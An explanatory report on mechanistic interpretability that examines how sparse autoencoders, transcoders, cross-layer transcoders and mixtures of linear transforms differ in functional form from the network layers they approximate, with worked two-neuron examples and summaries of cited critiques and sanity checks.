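# The mismatch of functional form between neural networks and their activation-based decompositions

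## What a network computes with, and what is fitted to its activations

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how the internal workings of a trained neural network produce its outputs. In many of its methods, researchers record the vectors that pass between a network's layers, train a simpler function to reproduce them, and then study that function. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that these fitted functions are built so differently from the network that explanations based on them are hard to tie back to it.

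### Parameters, activations and nonlinearities

Most language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds one vector, a list of numbers, for each token. This running vector is the residual stream. Each part of the network adds its output to the stream, so in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues can write the vector at any depth as a plain sum: the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier parts have added. (They leave out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, and so do the equations below.)

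Two kinds of part do the adding. Attention moves information between positions in the text. For each token an attention head computes a score against the tokens it may look at, a function called softmax turns the scores into shares that sum to one, and the head adds a mixture of those tokens' vectors, each first multiplied by a matrix, in those shares. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, handles one position at a time. Without its constant terms, an MLP layer is

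y = W_out σ(W_in x)

where x is the vector coming in and y the vector that the layer adds to the stream. Each row of the matrix W_in holds the input weights of one neuron. The nonlinearity σ acts on every neuron separately; ReLU, the simplest choice, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. Each column of W_out holds the direction in which one neuron writes its result.

A layer with two neurons, A and B, is enough to keep these things apart. Let A have input weights (1, −1) and write along (2, 0), let B have input weights (1, 1) and write along (1, −1), and let σ be ReLU. Two inputs then give:

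| | Input (2, 3) | Input (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons A and B before ReLU | (−1, 5) | (2, 4) |
| Neurons A and B after ReLU | (0, 5) | (2, 4) |
| Output y | (5, −5) | (8, −4) |

The parameters, or weights, are the eight numbers in the two matrices. In a real network, training sets them, and they stay the same for every input. The numbers in the table are activations, which exist only while the network processes a particular input. The ReLU is a fixed rule, neither a parameter nor an activation. Without it, W_out and W_in would multiply into one matrix with rows (3, −1) and (−1, −1). That matrix sends (2, 3) to (3, −5), whereas the layer sends it to (5, −5) because the ReLU sets neuron A's output to zero.

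While A is silent, its output weights have no effect. If (2, 0) were replaced by (200, 0), the input (2, 3) would still give (5, −5), although (3, 1) would now give (404, −4). Bushnaq and colleagues cite cases like this as one reason to think that a network uses only some of its parameters on any given input. A record of activations can also reveal little about weights, since the layer's activations on (2, 3) are the same whether the weight is 2 or 200.

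### Why researchers turned from neurons to dictionaries

The neuron looks like the natural unit of explanation for an MLP because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls a set of axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because rotating every vector in it and counter-rotating the weights on either side would leave the network's computation unchanged. Inside an MLP, the privileged basis gives some reason to hope that each neuron responds to one recognisable property of the input, or feature.

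Some neurons respond to one recognizable thing, such as the curve detectors in image classifiers. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, where most neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several things with no evident connection. Studying larger components does not help much. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, reports that attention heads are also polysemantic and that whole layers are too coarse a unit.

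The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than a space has dimensions by giving them directions that are not orthogonal. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a small network that compressed five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and recovered them through a ReLU. When the features were dense, meaning that most were present on most inputs, the trained network gave the two most important features an axis each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, meaning that each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

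Features represented by five directions in a plane interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also produces a reading of about 0.31, the cosine of that angle, along each of its two neighbours, and −0.81 along the other two. If a network subtracts 0.4 from all five readings and applies a ReLU, only the true feature's reading remains above zero. This method fails when several features are present together, so it depends on sparsity. A space of n dimensions holds only n orthogonal directions, but the number of nearly orthogonal ones can grow exponentially with n.

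Elhage and colleagues hypothesized from this that real networks may be noisily simulating much larger and sparser ones, in which each feature has its own neuron. If so, describing a layer with a much wider one is not arbitrary. But the evidence from language models is indirect. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis in these models, because polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features, and dictionary methods can find interpretable directions where there is no superposition.

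The superposition hypothesis led researchers to adopt different tools. Older techniques such as principal component analysis look for directions in activations, but they cannot return more directions than there are dimensions, which is too few under superposition. Sparse dictionary learning can return more. It came out of neuroscience and signal processing, where researchers described an image or a signal as a sum of a few elements from a large set. Modern versions learn this set from a network's activations.

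### The sparse autoencoder and the transcoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes one activation vector h, from a chosen place in the network, and rewrites it as a sum of a few learned directions:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z belongs to one latent, a word that Sharkey and colleagues note many researchers prefer to "feature", which has too many meanings already. A row of W_enc is the direction that a latent reads, and a column of W_dec the direction that it writes. There are usually several times as many latents as h has dimensions. Training lowers the quantity

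‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over a large body of text. The term on the left penalises errors of reconstruction. The term on the right adds up the sizes of the entries of z, and with a suitable λ it pushes most of them to zero on any one input. Counting the non-zero entries would be a more direct measure of sparsity, but a count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent could not learn from it. Some later versions do without the penalty and keep only the k largest entries.

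Researchers mostly work out what a latent stands for by looking at the text that activates it. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) automated this process. A language model reads passages on which a latent is active, writes a description, and uses it to predict the latent's activity on other passages. The latent's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. The resulting label describes when the latent is active but doesn't explain how the network's weights produce that activity.

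An SAE describes the contents of one place in the network. Getting from a latent before an MLP to a latent after it still means tracing through the neurons in between. The transcoder was designed to avoid this by describing the step instead of the place. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train one on the vector x that enters an MLP layer and ask it for the vector that comes out:

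z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

with the training quantity

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

By their account, the two methods differ only in training objective, since an SAE is trained to reconstruct its own input and a transcoder is trained to reconstruct the layer's output. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) also reads the input of one MLP, but its latents write to the outputs of both that MLP and later ones. The language model stays frozen during training. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses transcoders to look for planning in language models, the training runs use up to billions of tokens.

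The last formula contains MLP(x), the layer's output, but not W_in or W_out. To fit a transcoder to neurons A and B above, a researcher would supply pairs such as (2, 3) and (5, −5), and any other machine that produced the same pairs would lead to the same transcoder. Bushnaq and colleagues use the name activation-based decomposition for methods that fit simple functions to the step from one layer's activations to another's. This report also uses the term for SAEs, which fit simple parts to the activations at a single place. A surrogate is a fitted function that stands in for part of the network.

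### One function in two forms

For every number x,

x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

For an input of 3, the right-hand side is 3 − 0, and for −2 it is 0 − 2. The two sides are the same function because they give the same output for every input, but they differ in functional form, which is the way a function is built. The left side is a single connection of weight 1 with no nonlinearity, while the right side uses two neurons, each with a kink at zero, and the kinks cancel.

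The two forms give the same output for every input, but they differ in how they can be changed. Deleting the neuron that computes ReLU(−x) leaves a function that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. The form on the left has no such neuron. Its only adjustable number is the slope, and no choice of slope produces that function. A change to one form may therefore have no equivalent in the other.

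Surrogates are in a weaker position, since they match the network only approximately, and only on the kind of data used to fit them. On every input that activates both neurons A and B, such as (3, 1), the layer does exactly what the single matrix with rows (3, −1) and (−1, −1) does. A researcher whose data contained only such inputs could fit that matrix with zero error and report that the layer is linear, but the matrix would give the wrong output for (2, 3). The researcher could have predicted this failure from the weights and the ReLU, which show where neuron A switches off.

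### The claim as Goodfire's paper states it

In the introduction to the paper, which Goodfire published on 5 May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues write that the simpler functions are "of a different functional form to the original network". They write that this makes it hard to relate the explanations such methods produce to the parameters and nonlinearities that do the computing. As a result, they say, it is hard to know how to edit the parameters to change the network's algorithm precisely and predictably, and to predict how that algorithm will perform on data distributed differently from the data on which researchers studied it.

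If they are right, the losses are serious, because Sharkey and colleagues list both editing weights and predicting behaviour in unseen situations as goals for the field. But the introduction describes both as difficult rather than impossible, and it cites no experiment for either loss.

Its examples are transcoders and mixtures of linear transforms, a related method that replaces a layer with a set of sparsely used matrices. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* makes a slightly different complaint about SAEs, that they decode activations, which are the inputs and outputs of computations, and not the model itself. Sharkey and colleagues had already said much the same about all dictionary-learning methods in a January 2025 review: the methods decompose what goes into a mechanism and what comes out, and leave the mechanism to further analysis. Lee Sharkey and Lucius Bushnaq co-wrote both papers, so the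 agreement is not independent, and both now work on a rival approach, parameter decomposition, which splits up the weights. However, Neel Nanda, who helped develop transcoders, also co-wrote the review, although it warns that it does not necessarily reflect each author's views.

Bushnaq and colleagues write that activation-based methods also have not yet reached a satisfactory level of mechanistic faithfulness, which they treat as a separate fault from the mismatch. An explanation is mechanistically faithful if it computes its result the way the network does, rather than only matching the network's outputs. Either fault can occur without the other. A second two-neuron ReLU layer with different weights might agree with A and B on all the available data but work differently on other inputs, so it would have the right functional form without being mechanistically faithful. Conversely, if networks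 really do simulate larger sparse ones, a wide surrogate might follow the computation step by step despite its different form.

Bushnaq and colleagues nevertheless connect the two in their discussion. A surrogate with a different architecture can perform computations that the original architecture could not represent. Its faithfulness then depends on whether, before training, the researcher guessed the form of the network's computation well enough to choose a suitable replacement.

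## Why sparse autoencoder features are hard to connect through the weights

Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on the vectors entering an MLP layer and another on the vectors leaving it. To find out whether a latent in the first SAE causes a latent in the second to activate, the researcher has to trace the link through the layer's neurons.

### From one latent to another

Let latent i of the first SAE write along the direction d_i, and let latent j of the second SAE read along e_j. The vector entering the layer is

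x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b + ε

where the z's are the activations of the latents, b is a constant and ε is whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. The researcher projects d_i onto the input weights w_k of every neuron k, which gives the amount that latent i adds to that neuron's input. The next step is to apply the nonlinearity to each neuron's total input, and the last is to project the direction u_k in which each neuron writes onto e_j. Added up over all neurons, this gives what latent j reads:

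e_j · y = Σ_k (e_j · u_k) σ(w_k · x)

Without the nonlinearity, the link from i to j would be a single number, e_j · W_out W_in d_i, which holds for every input. With it, a small increase in latent i changes the reading at a rate of

Σ_k (e_j · u_k) σ′(w_k · x) (w_k · d_i)

where σ′ is the slope of the nonlinearity at the neuron's current input. The terms on either side of σ′ are fixed. The slope depends on x, and so on every other active latent and on the error ε.

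Neurons A and B from the previous section show how much this matters. Suppose that one latent writes along (1, 0) and a later latent reads along the same direction.

| Input x | Neurons above zero | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | A and B | 3 |
| (1, −3) | A | 2 |
| (2, 3) | B | 1 |
| (−3, 1) | neither | 0 |

Two neurons already give four answers, and n ReLU neurons can give up to 2ⁿ.

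Dunefsky and colleagues point out that SAE directions tend to be dense combinations of many neurons, so almost no terms drop out of the sum. The sum would be manageable if each latent involved only a few neurons, but the sparsity penalty in SAE training does nothing to align the latents' directions with neurons.

Researchers therefore often measure the link on particular inputs. They may use patching, which means changing the earlier latent's activation and observing the effect on the later one. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a latent for Polish surnames that, according to patching, is important for a later latent on one input. This result does not show whether English surnames would also activate the later latent, or whether the Polish surname latent is sometimes active without affecting it. Averaging over many inputs gives a more general measure, but does not show how much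 the link matters on any one input. The transcoder that Dunefsky and colleagues propose avoids the problem by replacing the neurons.

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how densely SAE latents are connected through an MLP. They trained SAEs on both sides of the MLP, with 32 latents active on each side for any token, and computed the slope from each active input latent to each active output latent. With ordinary SAEs, the resulting graph of 1,024 slopes per token was dense. When they also penalized the size of the slopes during training, most of the large slopes disappeared and reconstruction was only slightly worse. Part of the density therefore came from the choice of SAE dictionaries, and a different pair can make the same layer look much simpler.

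### A neuron with two features

Even a single neuron can make the link between two features depend on a third. If a neuron computes ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1), where the features f₁ and f₂ are each 0 or 1, then f₁ changes the neuron's output only when f₂ is 1. The link from f₁ to a later feature through this neuron therefore depends on f₂.

| f₁ | f₂ | Input to the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
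| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Neither feature has any effect alone. When both are on, the output rises by 1 for each unit increase in either feature. A common attribution method multiplies this gradient by the feature's activation, which gives each feature a credit of 1. The credits add up to 2, but the output is 1, because the constant −1 is not credited to either feature. Ablation gives the same credits, because removing either feature takes the output from 1 to 0.

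A researcher could make the credits add up by giving each feature a credit of one half. But those credits are also correct for a neuron that computes (f₁ + f₂)/2, where each feature does have an effect of its own. The researcher can't distinguish the two neurons using any pair of credits for this one input.

Averaging over a body of text has a different problem, because the strength of the link between f₁ and the output depends on what else is in the input. If f₂ is on in a tenth of the cases where f₁ is on, removing f₁ lowers the output by 0.1 on average over all of those cases. In a text where the two features always occur together, the average is 1, even though the neuron's weights are the same.

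This seems to conflict with a result from Farnik and colleagues, who found that the output latent responded to the input latent in nearly a straight line for the great majority of pairs. In 97.7% of 10 million pairs sampled from one layer of Pythia-410m, a small open language model, the slope almost exactly predicted the effect of lowering the input latent by 1. That is a large change, since the median activation was 2.5. However, these SAEs were trained with the penalty on slopes, which itself makes the responses straighter.

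However, the test changes one latent and holds the others at their values on that input. When f₁ and f₂ are each zero or one, the neuron above computes their product, f₁f₂. A product is linear in each factor, but its slope in one factor is the value of the other. Near-linearity is therefore good reason to trust a link on the input where a researcher measured it, but it doesn't show that the link is the same on other inputs.

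### Features of the activations and features of the model

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, argues that the latents themselves may be wrong, as well as hard to connect. The argument applies to any method that explains the inputs and outputs of layers in isolation, including SAEs, principal component analysis and the study of single neurons. Such methods are likely to find what the post calls features of the activations, which describe the statistical structure of the vectors at one place in the network. Understanding the network requires features of the model, which are the ones its computations use.

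The post suggests more precise definitions of both, in which features of the activations are those that allow the shortest description of the activations at each layer, and features of the model are those that make the causal graph of the whole network as simple as possible, with few edges and separate modules for separate jobs. The two can differ, and the post gives several examples.

Suppose a network takes in two numbers and treats them as independent, but in all the available data the pairs lie on a complicated curve. The curve will show up in the activations, and a researcher could easily mistake it for something the network has learned. Real data contain many regularities, and a finite network can use only some of them. Fully understanding the activations could therefore be harder than fully understanding the network.

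Even where the network does use a structure, it may divide it differently than an SAE does. For example, if a curve runs through ten dimensions, an SAE with 500 latents might assign each latent a tiny segment, while the network uses 100 directions that are coarse along most of the curve and very fine at a few places that matter for later layers. Both dictionaries describe the same activations, but most of their entries will not match. Finding where the fine divisions belong requires looking at the later layers. According to the post, SAEs do find a set of latents like this in GPT-2 small, an early language model, where the curve encodes a token's position in the text.

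In another example, a network processes blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents will learn one for each kind of object, because then only one latent is active at a time, whereas separate latents for colour and shape would need two. If three features from each of two groups are active at once, however, there are nine active combinations but only six active separate features, so a well-tuned SAE would learn the separate features. In a comment, Apollo accepted that SAEs can learn either, but argued that sparsity decides which, and that the network need not use the sparsest description.

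The example most closely tied to the weights is a layer of ten ReLU neurons that together approximate x². The layer's output weights combine the ten activations into one number, so only one direction in the ten-dimensional space matters and the nine orthogonal to it do not. Only the output weights make that direction special, so a method that uses just the activations has no basis for picking it out. One commenter who tried the example reported results consistent with this, and found that analysing gradients instead does reveal the right direction. The gradient of the output with respect to the activations is always a multiple of the output weights, so it supplies the information the activations lack.

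With one output, a researcher could just look at the output weights, so the post scales the example up to a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 such functions, each using ten neurons. Each neuron takes part in 20 functions on average, and the ten-dimensional subspaces overlap. An SAE would return many directions that cluster around these subspaces. These directions might well look related to recognisable tasks, judging by the text that activates them, yet interact with the next layer in a very complicated way.

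### The objections and Apollo's answers

Commenters on the forum LessWrong, where the post appeared, mostly accepted the examples but disputed how much follows from them. Several proposed checking features by their effects. If changing a direction in the activations changes the output accordingly, the network presumably uses that direction. The reply was that this test gives some evidence of a causal role, but a direction merely close to one the network uses would also pass.

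Others thought that existing methods already deal with the problem. An end-to-end SAE, for example, learns its dictionary by preserving the network's final output when the reconstruction replaces the original activation, so training rewards it less for representing structure that the network ignores. Transcoders also use activations from more than one place in the network. Apollo replied that this supports its argument, which is only that a good decomposition needs information about how the network computes, and doubted that these methods are sufficient in their current form. Another commenter argued that if an MLP only rotates a plane in which the data lie on a curve, a transcoder will still cut the curve into pieces and predict the rotated pieces. Apollo agreed that ordinary transcoders share many of the problems of SAEs.

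A more basic objection was that how the network divides things up may not matter much. If an SAE has latents for red squares and red circles, a researcher can add their effects to get the effect of red. On this view, knowing which human concepts are present would be a great achievement in itself. Apollo replied that the same argument could defend individual neurons, since they represent the activations without error and every feature is some combination of them. The commenter made the fair point that concepts such as "red square" are much easier to work with than raw neurons.

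The objection is a good one if the goal is only to know which concepts are present, but it is weaker if the goal is to predict what the network will do. With 20 colours and 20 shapes, the combined dictionary needs 400 latents, one for each combination, instead of 40. A combination that never occurred in the data has no latent, even though a network that reads colour and shape separately could handle it.

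One defence of studying activations is that weights alone do not reveal what the inputs represent, and the same weights could be safe when applied to one problem and unsafe when applied to another. This is a reason to keep studying data alongside weights, but it doesn't justify studying activations in isolation.

When a commenter suggested that the post contained no knockdown argument, Apollo agreed and said this was why the title includes "may be". That seems right. The constructed examples show that features of the activations can differ from features of the model, but how often they differ in real networks is an empirical question. Apollo was also not neutral, since the post recommends decomposing weights directly and mentions that Apollo was already trying to.

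### What SAEs miss in practice

Sharkey and colleagues note in their review that, in real models, SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had them. The latents thus depend on the choice of data even when the network's weights stay the same, which is awkward for a method that researchers hoped would find the fundamental units of computation.

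Strong pressure towards sparsity can also split one latent into several narrower ones, or keep a general latent from activating where a more specific one activates instead. SAEs assume that networks represent concepts as directions, but some models contain representations that do not fit this assumption. SAEs also do not explain the relative positions of features, which seem to reflect meaning and function. It is unclear how to apply them to representations that extend across several attention heads. They are computationally demanding, because a dictionary typically has more parameters than the original model has at that layer.

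Reconstruction error affects tracing most directly, because ε enters the input of every neuron. When researchers inserted a dictionary of 16 million latents into GPT-4, its predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. Some circuit methods include the error as an extra node, which makes the sums correct, but that node contains everything the latents missed. A linear function of the original activation can predict much of the error, so the error is not random noise.

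### Testing SAEs on random networks

If latents describe what a network has learned to compute, they should look different in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the original models and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, then scored automatic descriptions of the latents by how well a language model could use them to recognise further examples.

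In many settings, the trained and random versions had similar scores. For the largest model, their scores overlapped, while a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared scored near chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider for small models. A high score therefore does not by itself show that an SAE has found something the network learned.

One likely reason is that text already has sparse structure, which random weights preserve. If an input is x = Dz, where z has only a few nonzero entries, multiplying it by any matrix W gives (WD)z. This changes the directions but not the sparse z, so an SAE can still be trained to find it. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random MLPs make their inputs look sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

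Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models that the standard scores don't measure. Latents in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while latents in the random models responded to only one or a few tokens in every layer. So they do not claim that SAEs learn nothing about trained networks.

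Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the network. They first made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time on average, and gave the SAEs 3,200 latents. When some features were much more frequent than others, as in real text, three of four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them frequent. The fourth design, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on each input, recovered 43% of the features in this case and 99.9% when all features were equally frequent. The failure therefore depends on both the SAE design and the data.

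In a comparison on real language models, ordinary SAEs did only slightly better on two measures than versions whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting values. The restricted SAEs accounted for 79% of the variance at one setting, compared with 85% for ordinary SAEs, and in another design they scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90. They matched or beat ordinary SAEs on a test of causal editing, which involves changing latents so that the model places Paris in Japan but still treats French as the city's language. This result supports Apollo's doubts about using steering as a check.

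"Close to random" is a loose restriction, though, because it allowed each direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room for learning. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the share of variance fell to 58% and the editing score fell from a little over 0.7 to about 0.6. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

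Some latents that researchers had suspected were artefacts do seem to reflect the network. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines latents that are active on more than a tenth, or even half, of all tokens, and classifies some of them as tracking position in the text. But *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that similar functional behaviour does not guarantee that SAEs have reproducible features. Two SAEs that behave similarly but have different features would give a researcher two different sets of links through the same weights.

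The links between latents may be a better test than the labels. Farnik and colleagues repeated their measurements on a network with random weights and found that the slopes between latents were sparser in the trained network, so training had affected the connections. The difference was fairly small with ordinary SAEs but much larger with SAEs trained with the penalty on slopes, which takes account of the MLP's weights and nonlinearities as well as the activations on either side.

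## How a transcoder's form differs from the layer it replaces

The strength of the link between two SAE latents on either side of an MLP depends on the input. Dunefsky and colleagues developed their transcoder method to separate the part of the link that varies with the input from the part that doesn't.

### Fixed links between latents

Let latent i of a transcoder in one layer write along d_i, and let latent j of a transcoder in a later layer read along e_j. The residual stream is a sum, so the vector that reaches the later layer contains the earlier MLP's output as one of its terms. If the transcoder is accurate enough to stand in for that MLP, the term is z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … plus a constant, and latent i contributes

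z_i (d_i · e_j)

to what latent j reads. The activation z_i depends on the input. The dot product does not, and a researcher can compute it once without running the network.

In the earlier example with neurons A and B, the link through the layer had a strength of 3, 2, 1 or 0, depending on the input. Suppose a transcoder for this layer learned two latents identical to A and B. An earlier latent that writes along (1, 0) then has a fixed link of 1 to each of them. A later latent that reads along (1, 0) has fixed links of 2 from A and 1 from B. The total strength now depends only on which of the two latents are above zero. It is 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3 when both are, and 2 when only A is.

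This would work equally well without the transcoder, because the network's own neurons also have fixed weights. But a language model's neurons are hard to label, and many of them matter at once. A transcoder provides fixed links between units that are easier to understand, and only a few of these units are active on any one input. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 transcoder latents and 50 SAE latents without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in the activating text for 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents.

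The fixed link describes only latent i's contribution to latent j's input before the ReLU. If other contributions keep that input below zero, even a large positive contribution from latent i has no effect on latent j's output. A latent that computes ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1), like the neuron in the previous section, has a fixed link of 1 from f₁, but f₁ cannot activate it without f₂.

Links between positions in the text are only partly fixed, because the attention weights, which set how much a head takes from each token, depend on the input. Dunefsky and colleagues take those weights as given and trace only what passes through the head's matrix, so their circuits do not explain why a head attends to particular tokens.

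They tested the method by trying to identify what a latent in GPT-2 small responds to without looking at the text. They chose an input that activated the latent and traced its activation back to latents in earlier layers. To label the earliest ones, they took the dot product of each latent's read direction with the starting vector of every token in the vocabulary to find which tokens activate it most directly. The trace led to a semicolon at the current position, a year just before it, a surname before that, and an opening bracket further back. They guessed that the latent responds to semicolons in lists of academic citations, then confirmed this by reading the text that activated it most strongly.

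The trace's success is some evidence about the network as well as the transcoders. The traced latent reads a vector that the network's real MLPs helped produce, so the trace would probably have gone wrong if the earlier transcoders had been poor substitutes for them. But the direct links in the trace are products of one transcoder's write directions and another's read directions, and they don't include the MLPs' weights. If d_i · e_j is 0.8, that value describes a relation between two fitted functions, and no weight in the network corresponds to it.

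Another problem with fixed links is that they can connect latents that are never active together. When millions of latents share one residual stream, almost every pair has some link. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, calls links between latents that are never active together interference. It reports that many of the largest links of a latent that promotes the names of games led to latents with no evident connection to games. In a sample of 1,000 latents and about 150 million tokens, a significant proportion of even the largest positive links, those beyond the 99.9999th percentile, joined latents that were never active on the same token.

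They correct for this by multiplying each link by the source latent's average activation, weighted by how active the target is. A link of 10 between latents that are never active together then counts as 0, while a link of 0.1 counts as 2 if the source averages 20 when the target is active. This made the strongest links of the games latent much easier to interpret. But the corrected links depend on the text used to compute the averages, so they lose some of the advantage of fixed links. Ameisen and colleagues also found that many extremely small links were among the strongest after correction, so the correction does more than remove interference.

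### Neurons, latents and transforms

An ordinary transcoder is itself an MLP with one hidden layer. Its latents, like the network's neurons, each apply a threshold to a weighted sum. Suppose a unit of this kind receives separate contributions from the two numbers in an addition problem. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs contain the same four contributions. If the unit is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So no single neuron or latent of this kind can recognise "the sum is 5" in one step. Ameisen and colleagues use this to explain why they find intermediate latents that work like entries in a table, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

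An ordinary transcoder's functional form differs from the original layer's in width, units and, in many models, nonlinearity. The other surrogates differ more from the layer they replace.

A cross-layer transcoder has latents at every layer of the network. The latents at layer ℓ read the residual stream there, and the CLT's estimate of that layer's MLP output is

ŷ^ℓ = W^(1→ℓ) a¹ + W^(2→ℓ) a² + … + W^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

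where a^k holds the activations of the latents at layer k and W^(k→ℓ) their write directions into layer ℓ. The nonlinearity is JumpReLU, which sets a number to zero below a learned threshold and leaves it alone above.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has direct connections between layers that the network lacks. A CLT latent in layer 1 can write directly to the estimate of the layer 10 MLP's output, whereas a neuron in layer 1 can affect that MLP's output only by changing the input to its neurons. Ameisen and colleagues chose this design because networks often seem to repeat the same operation over many layers. For example, the residual stream tends to grow as it passes through a network, so information must grow with it to remain legible, and a CLT can represent this repeated amplification with a single latent. On one prompt about countries and capitals, the average path from input to output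 had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders. The shorter path is easier to read, but it may omit steps that the network takes.

Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, a preliminary report from Anthropic, replace latents with matrices. The surrogate computes

f(x) = Σ_t φ(e_t · x − b_t) U_t V_t x

Each term has a gate, φ(e_t · x − b_t), which is zero on most inputs. When the gate is nonzero, the term multiplies x by the matrix U_t V_t and scales the result by the gate's value. The term's output can therefore change direction with x, whereas a latent always writes in the same direction. Lindsey and colleagues meant this to remedy the way transcoders "shatter" a computation into very small pieces, such as the table entries for addition.

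But the mixture, unlike a transcoder, differs from the MLP in how its output scales with its input. If φ is ReLU and b_t is zero, doubling x doubles both the gate and the vector it scales, so the term's output becomes four times as large, whereas doubling the input of a ReLU layer without constant terms only doubles its output.

| | Units | Nonlinearity | Where a unit writes | What the description leaves out |
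|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer | Neurons | One per neuron, such as ReLU or GELU | One direction in its own layer's output | Nothing, but the neurons are hard to label |
| Transcoder | Latents, usually many more than the neurons | ReLU on each latent | One direction in its own layer's output | Reconstruction error and the layer's own neurons |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Latents at every layer | JumpReLU on each latent | A separate direction for its own and every later MLP's output | Reconstruction error, neurons, and possibly steps between layers |
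| Mixture of linear transforms | Low-rank matrices, each with a gate | Only in the gates | No fixed direction | Reconstruction error, neurons, and what the vectors going in and out represent |

The last entry is why Lindsey and colleagues use the mixture together with SAEs, which supply the latents that each transform connects.

Some variants fall in between. Skip transcoders add one linear transform to an ordinary transcoder. The Mixture of Decoders, which other researchers developed at the same time as the Anthropic mixture, uses full-rank matrices and saves space by sharing parameters between them. Bushnaq and colleagues' complaint about functional form applies to these variants too.

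The choice of form limits how a surrogate can respond to small changes in its input. A transcoder's slopes at any input form the matrix

Σ d_i e_iᵀ, summed over the active latents

whose rank cannot exceed the number of active latents. With 50 latents active in a space of 768 dimensions, at least 718 independent directions of change have no effect on the output until the change is large enough to activate another latent. An MLP layer with thousands of neurons can respond in all 768. Lindsey and colleagues compared the slopes of surrogates with those of the original layer in an 18-layer language model. Mixtures of transforms matched the original considerably better than transcoders with the same number of active units, and the transcoders matched it less well as they grew larger.

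### Simpler on each input, but larger

GPT-2 small, on which Dunefsky and colleagues carried out much of their circuit analysis, has a residual stream of width 768 and 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. Each neuron has 768 input weights and 768 output weights. A transcoder with 24,576 latents has eight times as many units, each with a read direction and a write direction of the same width. Leaving out constant terms, the counts are:

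| | Units | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layer | 3,072 | 2 × 3,072 × 768 ≈ 4.7 million |
| Transcoder | 24,576 | 2 × 24,576 × 768 ≈ 37.7 million |

The transcoder is simpler than the layer only once the input is known. If 50 of its 24,576 latents are active on an input x, the output is a weighted sum of 50 directions, and a researcher can ignore the other latents. But finding which 50 are active requires comparing x with all 24,576 read directions.

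A CLT is much larger still, because each latent needs a write direction for every layer it writes to. With 24,576 latents at each of 12 layers of width 768, the read directions contain about 226 million numbers and the write directions about 1.47 billion. The total of 1.7 billion is 30 times the number of weights in the 12 MLP layers the CLT replaces, and about 14 times the number of parameters in all of GPT-2 small. Ameisen and colleagues argue that a CLT can still be an efficient use of computing power, because it needs far fewer latents than separate transcoders to reach a given level of performance. Their largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active for each token.

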